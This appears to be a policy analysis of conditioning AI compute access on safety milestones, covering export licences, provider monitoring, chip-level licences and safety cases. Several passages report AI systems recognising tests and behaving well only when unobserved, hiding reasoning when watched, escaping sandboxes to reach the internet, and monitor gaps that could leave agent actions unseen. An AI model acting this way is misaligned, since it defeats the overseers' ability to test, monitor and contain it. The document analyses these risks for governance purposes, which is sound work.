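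In the Gulf, Washington negotiated with individual buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements. The general rules may now include a similar arrangement. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule requires a licence for the Emirates but exempts transactions involving only certain preapproved entities, but Katten and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) list only the other five countries.

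Security in these deals mostly means keeping the chips, and the computing power they provide, from people who shouldn't have them. A buyer could meet all these conditions and still train an untested model.

### Licences that would depend on safety work

A safety licence would have to depend on the developer's conduct. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let a company gather a very large concentration of advanced chips only if it complies with frontier AI rules. A national regulator would grant permission. The developer would first have to give notice of large training runs, and later perhaps submit a safety case for each one, describing the abilities it expected the model to have, its security measures and its testing plans. Outside assessors could review the case.

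Belfield describes two further controls, which would let the regulator withhold approval for a particular training run or for the release of a finished model. Alder already has enough chips for a very large run, so refusing it another 100,000 would only slow its next model, while refusing the run could prevent it. However, it is much harder for a regulator to see what a developer does with chips it already owns than to see whether a shipment has arrived. Belfield would therefore have the largest data centres send usage reports to auditors, and says regulators should halt runs that break the rules.

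The evidence is the weakest part of the proposal. A safety case written before training has to predict what the model will be able to do, and Belfield acknowledges that developers often learn this only after training or even after release. He therefore uses the amount of compute as the trigger. This lets the regulator identify which runs to examine, but the examination would still rest partly on forecasts. His answer to complaints about cost is more convincing. Only a few companies can afford runs of this size, and the paperwork would cost them very little compared with the run.

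Belfield extends the idea to whole countries in a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agreement would give governments a strong reason to regulate, but denying a country a certificate would also stop its careful developers from importing those chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

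The global "pause button" goes further, because it could stop chips that are already running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by independent researchers, describes a system that would halt training runs above a set amount of compute. In one version, each chip shuts down or slows severely after a set number of operations, until its owner obtains a new licence from a national regulator or a treaty body. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it if the risk rose or the owner broke safety rules.

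At the speed assumed earlier, one of Alder's chips does about 10^21 operations in 29 days. A regulator that issued each chip a budget of that size could stop all 100,000 chips within about a month by not renewing the budgets. But inference uses the same budget as training, so a refusal would also cut off Alder's customers unless the licence could distinguish between the two.

The proposal deliberately uses the count of operations as its main evidence. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities cannot catch dangers nobody thought of, so they would use test results mainly to lower the limit as better algorithms make each operation more productive. If the limit applies to everybody, Alder gains nothing from an excellent safety case, because it still can't get permission for a larger run. Tying renewal to an accepted safety case would restore the incentive to make a good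 one, but it would also raise the same doubts about tests that led Al Ramiah and colleagues to rely on compute.

The pause button also includes licences further up the supply chain. Chip makers would need permission to produce more than a set quota and could lose their licences for exceeding it, while national export agencies would decide how many chips each buyer could import. These controls use familiar legal tools, whereas the budget inside the chip is largely untried. According to the proposal, a version of that budget in firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could be ready within a year but would offer little resistance to tampering. More secure hardware would need several years of research.

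### Licences as bargaining tools

A government that can refuse chips on safety grounds can also trade its approval for something else it wants. Events around the November rule show why this objection is serious. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had wanted to blacklist it for months. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported that Trump said his administration had "two different views" and called both acceptable. The rule came out on the day he left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, and China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion.

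This suggests that diplomacy can affect when Washington restricts chips, though it does not show that anyone traded the rule for a concession. If a safety licence worked the same way, developers would have good reason to spend money on lobbying instead of testing, because a foreign developer with a strong safety case could lose its chips over a tariff dispute, and a careless one could get them because its government had signed a trade deal.

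The main reply is that governments already bargain with chips, and a well-written safety licence would give them less room to do so. A statute could specify the required evidence in advance, assign the decision to an assessor with no role in trade policy, set a deadline for it and allow an appeal to a court. Belfield openly proposes using chips as leverage to get developers to accept oversight, but every developer could obtain them on the same terms. The November rule shows why the drafting matters, since nobody can negotiate over whether 16.2 million is more than 12 million, whereas almost anything can influence a case-by-case review.

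The reply works well for a licence that a domestic regulator grants to domestic developers. It works less well for exports, because a government can lawfully refuse an export licence on national security or foreign policy grounds and will not readily give up that power. An agency can also reinterpret its own rules after the fact, so a developer can't plan years of safety work around a licence condition. For example, BIS now says its 2023 control always required a licence when a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

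Existing law may not authorise a safety licence. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the November rule, since the agency had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it clearer powers. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Export law is an even weaker basis for a safety condition on an American developer that uses chips in the United States, because nothing crosses a border. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new statute, and could decide in it how much room to leave for bargaining.

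## How a compute provider could check and enforce a condition

Whether a statute or a contract sets the condition, someone has to check that the developer is meeting it and act if it isn't. Much of that work would fall to the compute provider, which runs the machines and can switch them off. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe four roles for a provider: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They interviewed six commercial providers and concluded that providers already have the data needed for much of this work.

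### One training run through the four roles

Suppose the assessor accepts Alder's safety case on 20 May 2027. The provider delivers the 100,000 new chips that day, and Alder uses all of them for a single 60-day training run.

As securer, the provider guards the building, keeps the chips' built-in software up to date and separates Alder's network from those of other customers. This matters to a safety condition because a thief who copied the finished model's weights could run it somewhere the condition doesn't apply. Alder still has to protect its own accounts and train its staff. Heim and colleagues think good practice on both sides would stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

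As record keeper, the provider logs who ordered the chips, how many ran and for how long, most of which it needs anyway to bill Alder. It could keep the details private until a regulator or a court asked for them. If the model later caused harm, investigators could use the log to establish who trained it and when, without relying on Alder's own records.

The verifier compares those records with what the developer has declared. Alder has told the provider that 60,000 of its old chips serve customers, and that the new ones will train one model with no more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The provider checks Alder's identity, the kind of work each group of chips is doing and the running total of operations.

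The provider enforces the condition by holding back the new chips until 20 May and stopping the run if it exceeds the approved total. Heim and colleagues suggest that a law could bar providers from supplying compute for a very large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. They would keep enforcement separate from verification because a regulator may order a cut-off based on intelligence the provider never saw, and some violations the provider discovers may deserve a milder response.

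### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

The amount of compute is easier to establish, because the provider bills for chips and hours. In 60 days, Alder's new chips could do 5.2 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 2.1 × 10^26 at 40% of that speed, as assumed earlier. Alder's limit of 2.5 × 10^26 falls between these figures, so billing data alone cannot show whether Alder stayed below it. For a closer estimate, the provider can read counters inside the chips that record how many instructions they execute, or measure the data flowing to and from the chips' memory.

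To infer the type of work, the provider has to combine several signals. Heim and colleagues list these among others:

| Signal | What it suggests | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and network connections ordered | What kind of job the customer is equipped to run | Yes, to set up the service |
| Hours of use | The most compute a job can have used | Yes, for billing |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training or serving users | Some do |
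| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working on the same job | Some do |
| Activity of the chips' cores and memory | How many operations the chips actually did | Some do |
| Code, training data and model | What the customer is building | No, and the service usually prevents it |

When Heim and colleagues wrote, a frontier training run was recognisable by its tens of thousands of chips, which worked at a nearly constant rate, exchanged data with each other in regular patterns and had little contact with the internet. Chips that serve users are in constant contact with the internet, and their load tends to rise and fall with demand.

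Software can learn to recognise such profiles. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, classifiers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware, and the jobs and hardware in a commercial data centre vary much more. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a year and 10 were frontier training runs, software that was right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 other jobs. Most of the resulting reports to a regulator would be false alarms.

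Heim and colleagues would therefore have customers declare what they are doing, use software to check the declarations, and have staff investigate doubtful cases. This should work reasonably well for Alder, which has declared its run and has little reason to disguise it. A customer that wanted to hide a run could alter its profile, although this would usually make the run less efficient. Providers would also have to keep updating their classifiers, because the profiles change as training methods do. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so some of the training looks like inference.

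### Why someone else has to certify the milestone

None of these signals shows whether the resulting model is safe. If Alder trained two models of the same size on the same chips and one learned to deceive its testers, the two runs could draw the same power and generate the same traffic. The provider can't tell safety research from capability research either, which matters for any rule on how developers divide their compute. It can't confirm that Alder ran a particular safety test without reading Alder's code and data, which providers generally promise not to do.

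Confidential computing might narrow this gap. It runs code in a part of the processor that outsiders can't read, and it can produce a signed statement of what ran. Alder could then prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. The signed statement also wouldn't show whether the test was good, and a model can score very well on a poor test.

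An assessor therefore has to judge whether Alder has reached the milestone, whatever it requires, and tell the provider yes or no.

The approval should contain limits that the provider can check, such as 100,000 chips, 2.5 × 10^26 operations and an expiry date of 30 September 2027. An approval without limits would be too vague, because the provider doesn't know which model its chips are training and couldn't tell if Alder used the approval for one model to train another. With limits, the provider could pause the run automatically at the limit. If Alder trained a different model within the same limits, the provider would not notice, and the assessor would have to discover the switch by examining the finished model.

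### Knowing who the customer is

All of this assumes that the provider knows which customer it is running a job for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a check borrowed from banking, where institutions must establish who a client is and who owns it. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations, which they would initially set at about the level of the largest existing models and review regularly. Customers would have to pass the checks before reaching the threshold.

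The provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and details of its beneficial owners (the people who substantially control the company or own at least 25% of it). It would check these against government registers, ask what the compute is for, and investigate anyone the customer sublets it to. Afterwards it would watch for changes, such as an order much larger than the stated project needs.

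The provider would also report high-risk customers to the government. The suggested warning signs include links to a country of concern, unclear funding sources, and a request for far more compute than the leading models use. A frontier developer might make such a request for every new model, so a report could only be a reason to look more closely.

For a well-known company like Alder, the identity checks are a formality. They would be more useful for showing regulators which other companies have reached frontier scale, and for stopping a developer that had failed a milestone from returning under another name. Egan and Heim suggest that if safety commitments became mandatory, the provider could use the same checks to confirm that a customer was meeting them. It could collect the assessor's yes or no at that point. Egan and Heim also note that verifying that every large customer is a real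 legal entity would make it harder for an AI system that had escaped control to rent compute.

Banking shows that such duties need penalties. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. A fine of that size would matter little to a compute provider, because it is less than an hour's rent on 100,000 B300s at the November price.

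People often complain about the cost of the banking rules, and US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The compute scheme should be far cheaper because it would cover only a few very large customers. The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a judgement that customer checks by cloud firms are incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that the customers concerned are corporations, which privacy law protects less than individuals. That is mostly right, but Egan and Heim would have providers collect the birth dates and home addresses of owners and key staff, which are personal data.

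### From a question to a suspension

Suppose that in June the 60,000 chips Alder declared for serving customers start running at a steady rate with almost no outside traffic, which suggests they are being used for training. The provider could first ask Alder for an explanation, as a bank asks about an unusual payment. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a customer who wants a large batch of documents processed.

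If the answer is unsatisfactory, the provider could flag the case to the regulator and reduce the number of chips available to Alder while someone investigates. Stronger responses include stopping the suspicious job, imposing a fine, and closing the account and reporting Alder to the authorities. Closing an account is technically easy, and providers already do it, but stopping one job will usually be better because it spares Alder's customers. The provider can stop a job by switching off a group of machines, but it can't reliably block one model, because it doesn't know which machines are running it.

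Heim and colleagues say governments would need to write formal rules for when a developer may use compute at a given scale, and give developers a way to appeal and to correct violations. The rules should probably also specify in advance how the provider responds to each type of violation. Otherwise the provider would have to improvise a response to its largest customer, and would be tempted to do no more than ask questions.

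### Licences built into chips

A provider can switch off machines in its own data centre, but not chips that a developer owns and runs. A licence built into the chip would work in both cases. The global pause button described earlier relies on such licences, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a simple design.

The licence is a small file that contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps in which a chip works. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks that the signature is genuine and the chip number is its own. The serial number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice. The chip then adds the allowance to a meter, which counts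 down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, the chip sends an error message and does no more computing until it receives a new licence.

Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that licences could arrive on physical media as well as over a network, so the system could include chips with no internet connection.

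The technology is plausible but immature. Petrie thought in 2024 that existing chips could get a firmware version quickly, because public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary security features. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report from a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) still treated licensing as a future option and listed several unsolved problems. The hardest may be protecting the chip from a skilled attacker with physical access to it and possibly a government's resources. For now, a chip licence would suit a cooperative developer like Alder much better than a hostile state.

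O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more selective control that would limit how many chips can connect to one another. Frontier training needs very large groups of connected chips, while serving a model to users usually takes far fewer. A regulator could in principle use this limit to prevent a large training run without cutting off Alder's customers.

### When a renewal fails by mistake

An accident could also stop a licence from arriving. The regulator's server might break down, or a clerk might leave some of Alder's chips off a list. Under Petrie's design, a chip without a licence stops whatever the reason. If this happened to all 100,000 of Alder's old chips, its customers would lose their service and its experiments would halt. Alder could restart the experiments from the last saved copies, but three idle days would waste about $52 million in rent if the chips rented for as much as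 B300s did in November.

Petrie proposes storing several licences on each chip. With four six-day licences in reserve, the regulator would have more than three weeks to correct an error before any chip stopped, but it would have to wait just as long to halt a dangerous run. A smaller reserve would allow a faster emergency stop but leave less time to correct mistakes. The regulator could give large reserves to chips that serve customers and small ones to chips used for training. Somebody would then have to check that Alder kept the two groups apart, which the provider could do with the signals it already collects.

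Owners might also hoard licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. A thief who obtained the signing key could license any chip, so the system could require signatures from several regulators. Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, since they might avoid refusals that would bring them bad publicity.

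### Owned, split and distributed compute

A developer that owns its data centres is both provider and customer. The meters and counters still work, but no independent party reads them. Heim and colleagues see an unusually strong incentive for false reporting here, because both sides of the company gain from faster progress. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and possibly licences for the largest providers. They would apply the same rules to internal use as to rented compute. These measures require a regulator with staff and legal powers.

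Alder might also rent from several providers, perhaps to get a better price or to avoid depending on one of them. Each provider would see only its own share, so none would know whether the total exceeded Alder's approved limit. The providers could pool their records, but sharing customer information with competitors raises the antitrust problem again, and Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on it. It would probably be simpler for each provider to report its figures in a standard form to the regulator, which would add them up. Few providers can supply enough compute for a frontier run, so adding the figures should be manageable.

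Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that newer methods could allow frontier-scale training on hardware spread over many sites. Satellite images and power bills still reveal the largest data centres, but a regulator can no longer rely on them alone. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for the memory and computing power of clusters.

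### Risk that arises when models run

Even a provider that knew about every training run would miss some of the risk, because a model can become more capable after training ends. Goemans and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra compute a model uses when it reasons for longer, and partly to the tools and software that people connect to it. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. Alder's assessor could approve a model in good faith, and customers could make it considerably more capable a few months later.

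Existing rules mostly do not cover inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, like the threshold in the revoked US order, applies to training and attaches no duty to inference.

Goemans and colleagues consider whether cloud firms could fill the gap. A provider could look for unusual surges in inference, but dangerous uses may not need enough compute to stand out. Scanning what customers type would reveal more, but it would be much more intrusive and expensive. They think the most promising approach is a combination. The provider would inspect selected logs when there is a surge and an automatic filter also raises a warning, unless the use fits the known business of a verified customer. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would bear some of the cost of such monitoring, but the obstacles they describe are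 real.

Ansari is more optimistic about the technology, rating 15 of 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference as having a technical basis already in commercial use. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The ratings measure whether the technology exists, not whether it would work well as a safeguard. None of the methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

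Alder is an easier case, because it wants to keep its chips and has agreed to outside assessment. Its contract could require a new approval whenever it asked for many more chips to serve customers. The provider could count these as easily as training chips, but the assessor would have to retest the model with the tools customers had connected to it.

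## Safety milestones as the test for more compute

A provider that will release 100,000 chips only when Alder reaches a safety milestone has to define that milestone in writing. It could require Alder to pass a test, meet a security standard, get a safety case accepted or keep estimated risk below a limit. A developer could meet any of these requirements with an unsafe system, though in different ways.

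| Milestone | Evidence | Judge | How an unsafe system could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability or alignment test | Scores on set tasks | The developer, a government institute or an outside tester | The model recognises the test, or the test omits the real danger |
| Security standard for weights | Audits, access records, results of attempted break-ins | A security auditor | Thieves stay out, but the model itself is dangerous |
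| Accepted safety case | A written argument with supporting evidence | An assessor or regulator | One premise is false and the reviewer misses it |
| Limit on estimated risk | Probabilities of disaster over a coming period | A panel of assessors | The assessors share a blind spot or give in to pressure |

### Tests that a model can recognise

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, while alignment tests measure whether it behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to do otherwise. A developer could pass a test of dangerous abilities by not trying very hard to bring them out, because a low score is the reassuring result. Developers' own policies therefore call for tests that elicit a model's full capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

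Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret if the model can detect the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, detected tests about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases, but never when it recognises a test, and it passes if it misbehaves in at most 1% of tests. If it recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 2% of all tests and fails. If it recognises 95%, it misbehaves in 0.2% and passes, although it is just as dangerous in use. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop work if the rate reaches a set level, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

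Tests are still worth running because a bad score is strong evidence of a problem. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it more deceptive than its predecessor, and the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A good score is only weak evidence of safety, so although Alder's provider could reasonably refuse chips because of a bad score, it should want more evidence than a good one before supplying them.

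### Security standards and safety cases

A security standard protects a model's weights from thieves. Auditors check who can reach the weights, and hired attackers try to steal them. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, proposes a framework that includes these measures. BestHub's requirements include protection of the weights, regular penetration tests and reports of serious incidents. Companies have hired auditors for such work for decades, so a competent judge should be easier to find for this milestone than for the others.

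Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. This suggests it is searching hard, but nobody knows how many problems remain. Even perfect security would not stop a paying customer from using the model in a cyberattack, nor would it correct a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Security work traditionally concentrates on keeping attackers out, but a standard for frontier training would also have to cover AI agents trying to get out, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

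A safety case can cover all these dangers in one argument, but only for a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case for a chatbot gives little evidence that the same model would be safe with access to a bank's computers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well as deployment, as a condition on training compute requires.

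The weak point in a safety case is usually a premise. Suppose Alder argues that its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a model trains, stops 99% of escape attempts and that its monitors catch 99% of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, as the safety case assumes, one attempt in 10,000 gets through undetected. But if whatever opens the sandbox also disables the monitors, one in 100 does, which is 100 times the rate in the safety case, even though its arithmetic is correct.

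Reviewers may also receive a document written mainly to satisfy them. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game. He thinks Anthropic has already shown that it will write one document for the law (its compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI) and another "for real" (its own safety policy).

### Conditions that developers set for themselves

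Developers have tied their own compute to safety work since 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as additional compute. Anthropic's policy allowed a larger increase between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* calls the shorter interval wiser if OpenAI could keep to it. One important ability had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and a dangerous one might need only a threefold increase.

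Regular tests achieve little if a bad result has no consequences. The three policies that METR compared all had conditions for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate, but the people judging the safeguards were mostly insiders. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind's internal councils, and a Safety Advisory Group that reports to OpenAI's leadership and a board committee.

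Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds, and the company pledged to pause development if it didn't have those safeguards. The pledge set a safety milestone with no deadline. Version 3 of the policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

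Whether the policy requires a pause now depends on the state of the race between AI companies as well as the danger of the model. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a lead of a few months doesn't count as significant, the policy will almost never require a pause. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but a compute provider can't base a condition on what a customer may choose to do.

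OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since 2025. It allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable requirements, as 80,000 Hours points out. There is a serious argument for both clauses, because if a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the pause may not make anyone safer. But this is an argument against pausing alone, and it is much weaker when someone else imposes the same condition on every large developer.

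### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its most important training twice within two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical level of hacking ability. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

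On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

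The evidence for this restart was mostly about containment rather than whether the models behaved better. OpenAI, which assessed its own repairs, reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route, or one that monitors would notice too late.

Outside evidence gives some reason for caution. On 22 October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

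During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

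Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks. They should not give the software that scores a model access to its written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. They should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter. A live monitor should alert an engineer to dangerous behaviour and pause the run automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still release the model carelessly.

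OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) has since described a wider system, in which models need one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This resembles conditional access, except that the company sets the condition, judges whether it has been met and decides what follows.

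Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that a voluntary pause happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. A compute provider's records could at least confirm that no frontier training run took place on its machines.

### The threshold proposals of 30 November 2026

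Anthropic and OpenAI both want conditions that would bind their competitors too, and on 30 November each published a proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

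The pacing element is the most directly relevant to compute. Diario TI reports that Amodei would have a regulator block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He prefers this to capping computing power. A qualified agency, perhaps CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, would set the thresholds. Amodei gives no values for them.

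Under Amodei's rule, Alder could train a larger model as long as safety had kept up, so it would still have the incentive for safety work that a flat cap removes. It could also buy as many chips as it liked to serve its existing models.

A capability threshold is harder to enforce than a compute cap. The regulator would probably have to test partly trained versions of a model and stop the training run if one crossed the threshold. It would also need a way to decide whether a safety gain matches a capability gain, and the two have no common unit.

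In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

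OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. It is calculated by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reversing the sign, and raising *e* to the result. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

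Perplexity changes smoothly and is easy to compute, but it is a poor basis for comparing companies. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −1,000 for each model. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 800, their perplexities are *e*^1, or about 2.7, and *e*^1.25, or about 3.5. A legal threshold at 3 would treat these equally good models differently unless a standard specified the text and the unit used for averaging.

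InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between developers and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The company also did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits. A chip provider could do so by holding Alder's order until an assessor confirmed that Alder's monitors worked. For example, testers could plant 1,000 dangerous actions in an agent's records and require the monitors to find at least 990. Monitors that miss real dangerous actions could still pass this test if the planted ones were easier to spot.

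### Evaluators inside the companies

All these milestones need an assessor who can see more than the developer chooses to show. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei proposed in September that embedded evaluators check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both a model and its training. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators.

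The compute provider can't tell whether Alder is using its approval for one model to train another, but an evaluator who could read the code and follow the training run would probably notice.

The access has so far fallen short of what was promised. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to intellectual property, since even a well-meaning company has secrets its competitors want. Diario TI relays a TechCrunch report that METR found Anthropic's capability progress had nearly doubled in a year, but that the company had withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. To address this, Alder's contract could list the records an evaluator must see and treat a refusal to show them as a failed milestone. The evaluator could read trade secrets on Alder's premises and send the provider only the verdict.

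### The charge of regulatory capture

Conditions on compute could greatly benefit companies that already have plenty of it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In a story reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he describes audits and assessments as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August he had compared an approval regime to the DMV, the office where Americans queue for driving licences.

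The point about fixed costs is sound. Suppose preparing a safety case and having it assessed costs $50 million. At the late-November price for B300s, that is about 0.8% of a year's rent on Alder's 100,000 new chips, but nearly 80% of a year's rent for a startup with 1,000 chips.

A threshold can exempt the startup. Amodei's November outline applies only to frontier companies. According to BestHub, the framework in his June essay would have covered only developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and had over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. At the speed assumed for Alder's chips, 1,000 of them would need about 290 days to do 10^25 operations, so nearly all small custom models would be exempt. Sacks's objection is stronger for a company with 10,000 chips that hopes to catch up with the leaders. A public fund could pay for such a company's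 first assessments, or fees could rise with the amount of compute.

An exemption also has critics. Safety advocates point out in Ya Libnan that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, makes the opposite complaint in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

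In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that the companies' fears are genuine. Their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Experts with no stake in the large developers are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that frightening the public would be a very foolish way to seek a commercial advantage.

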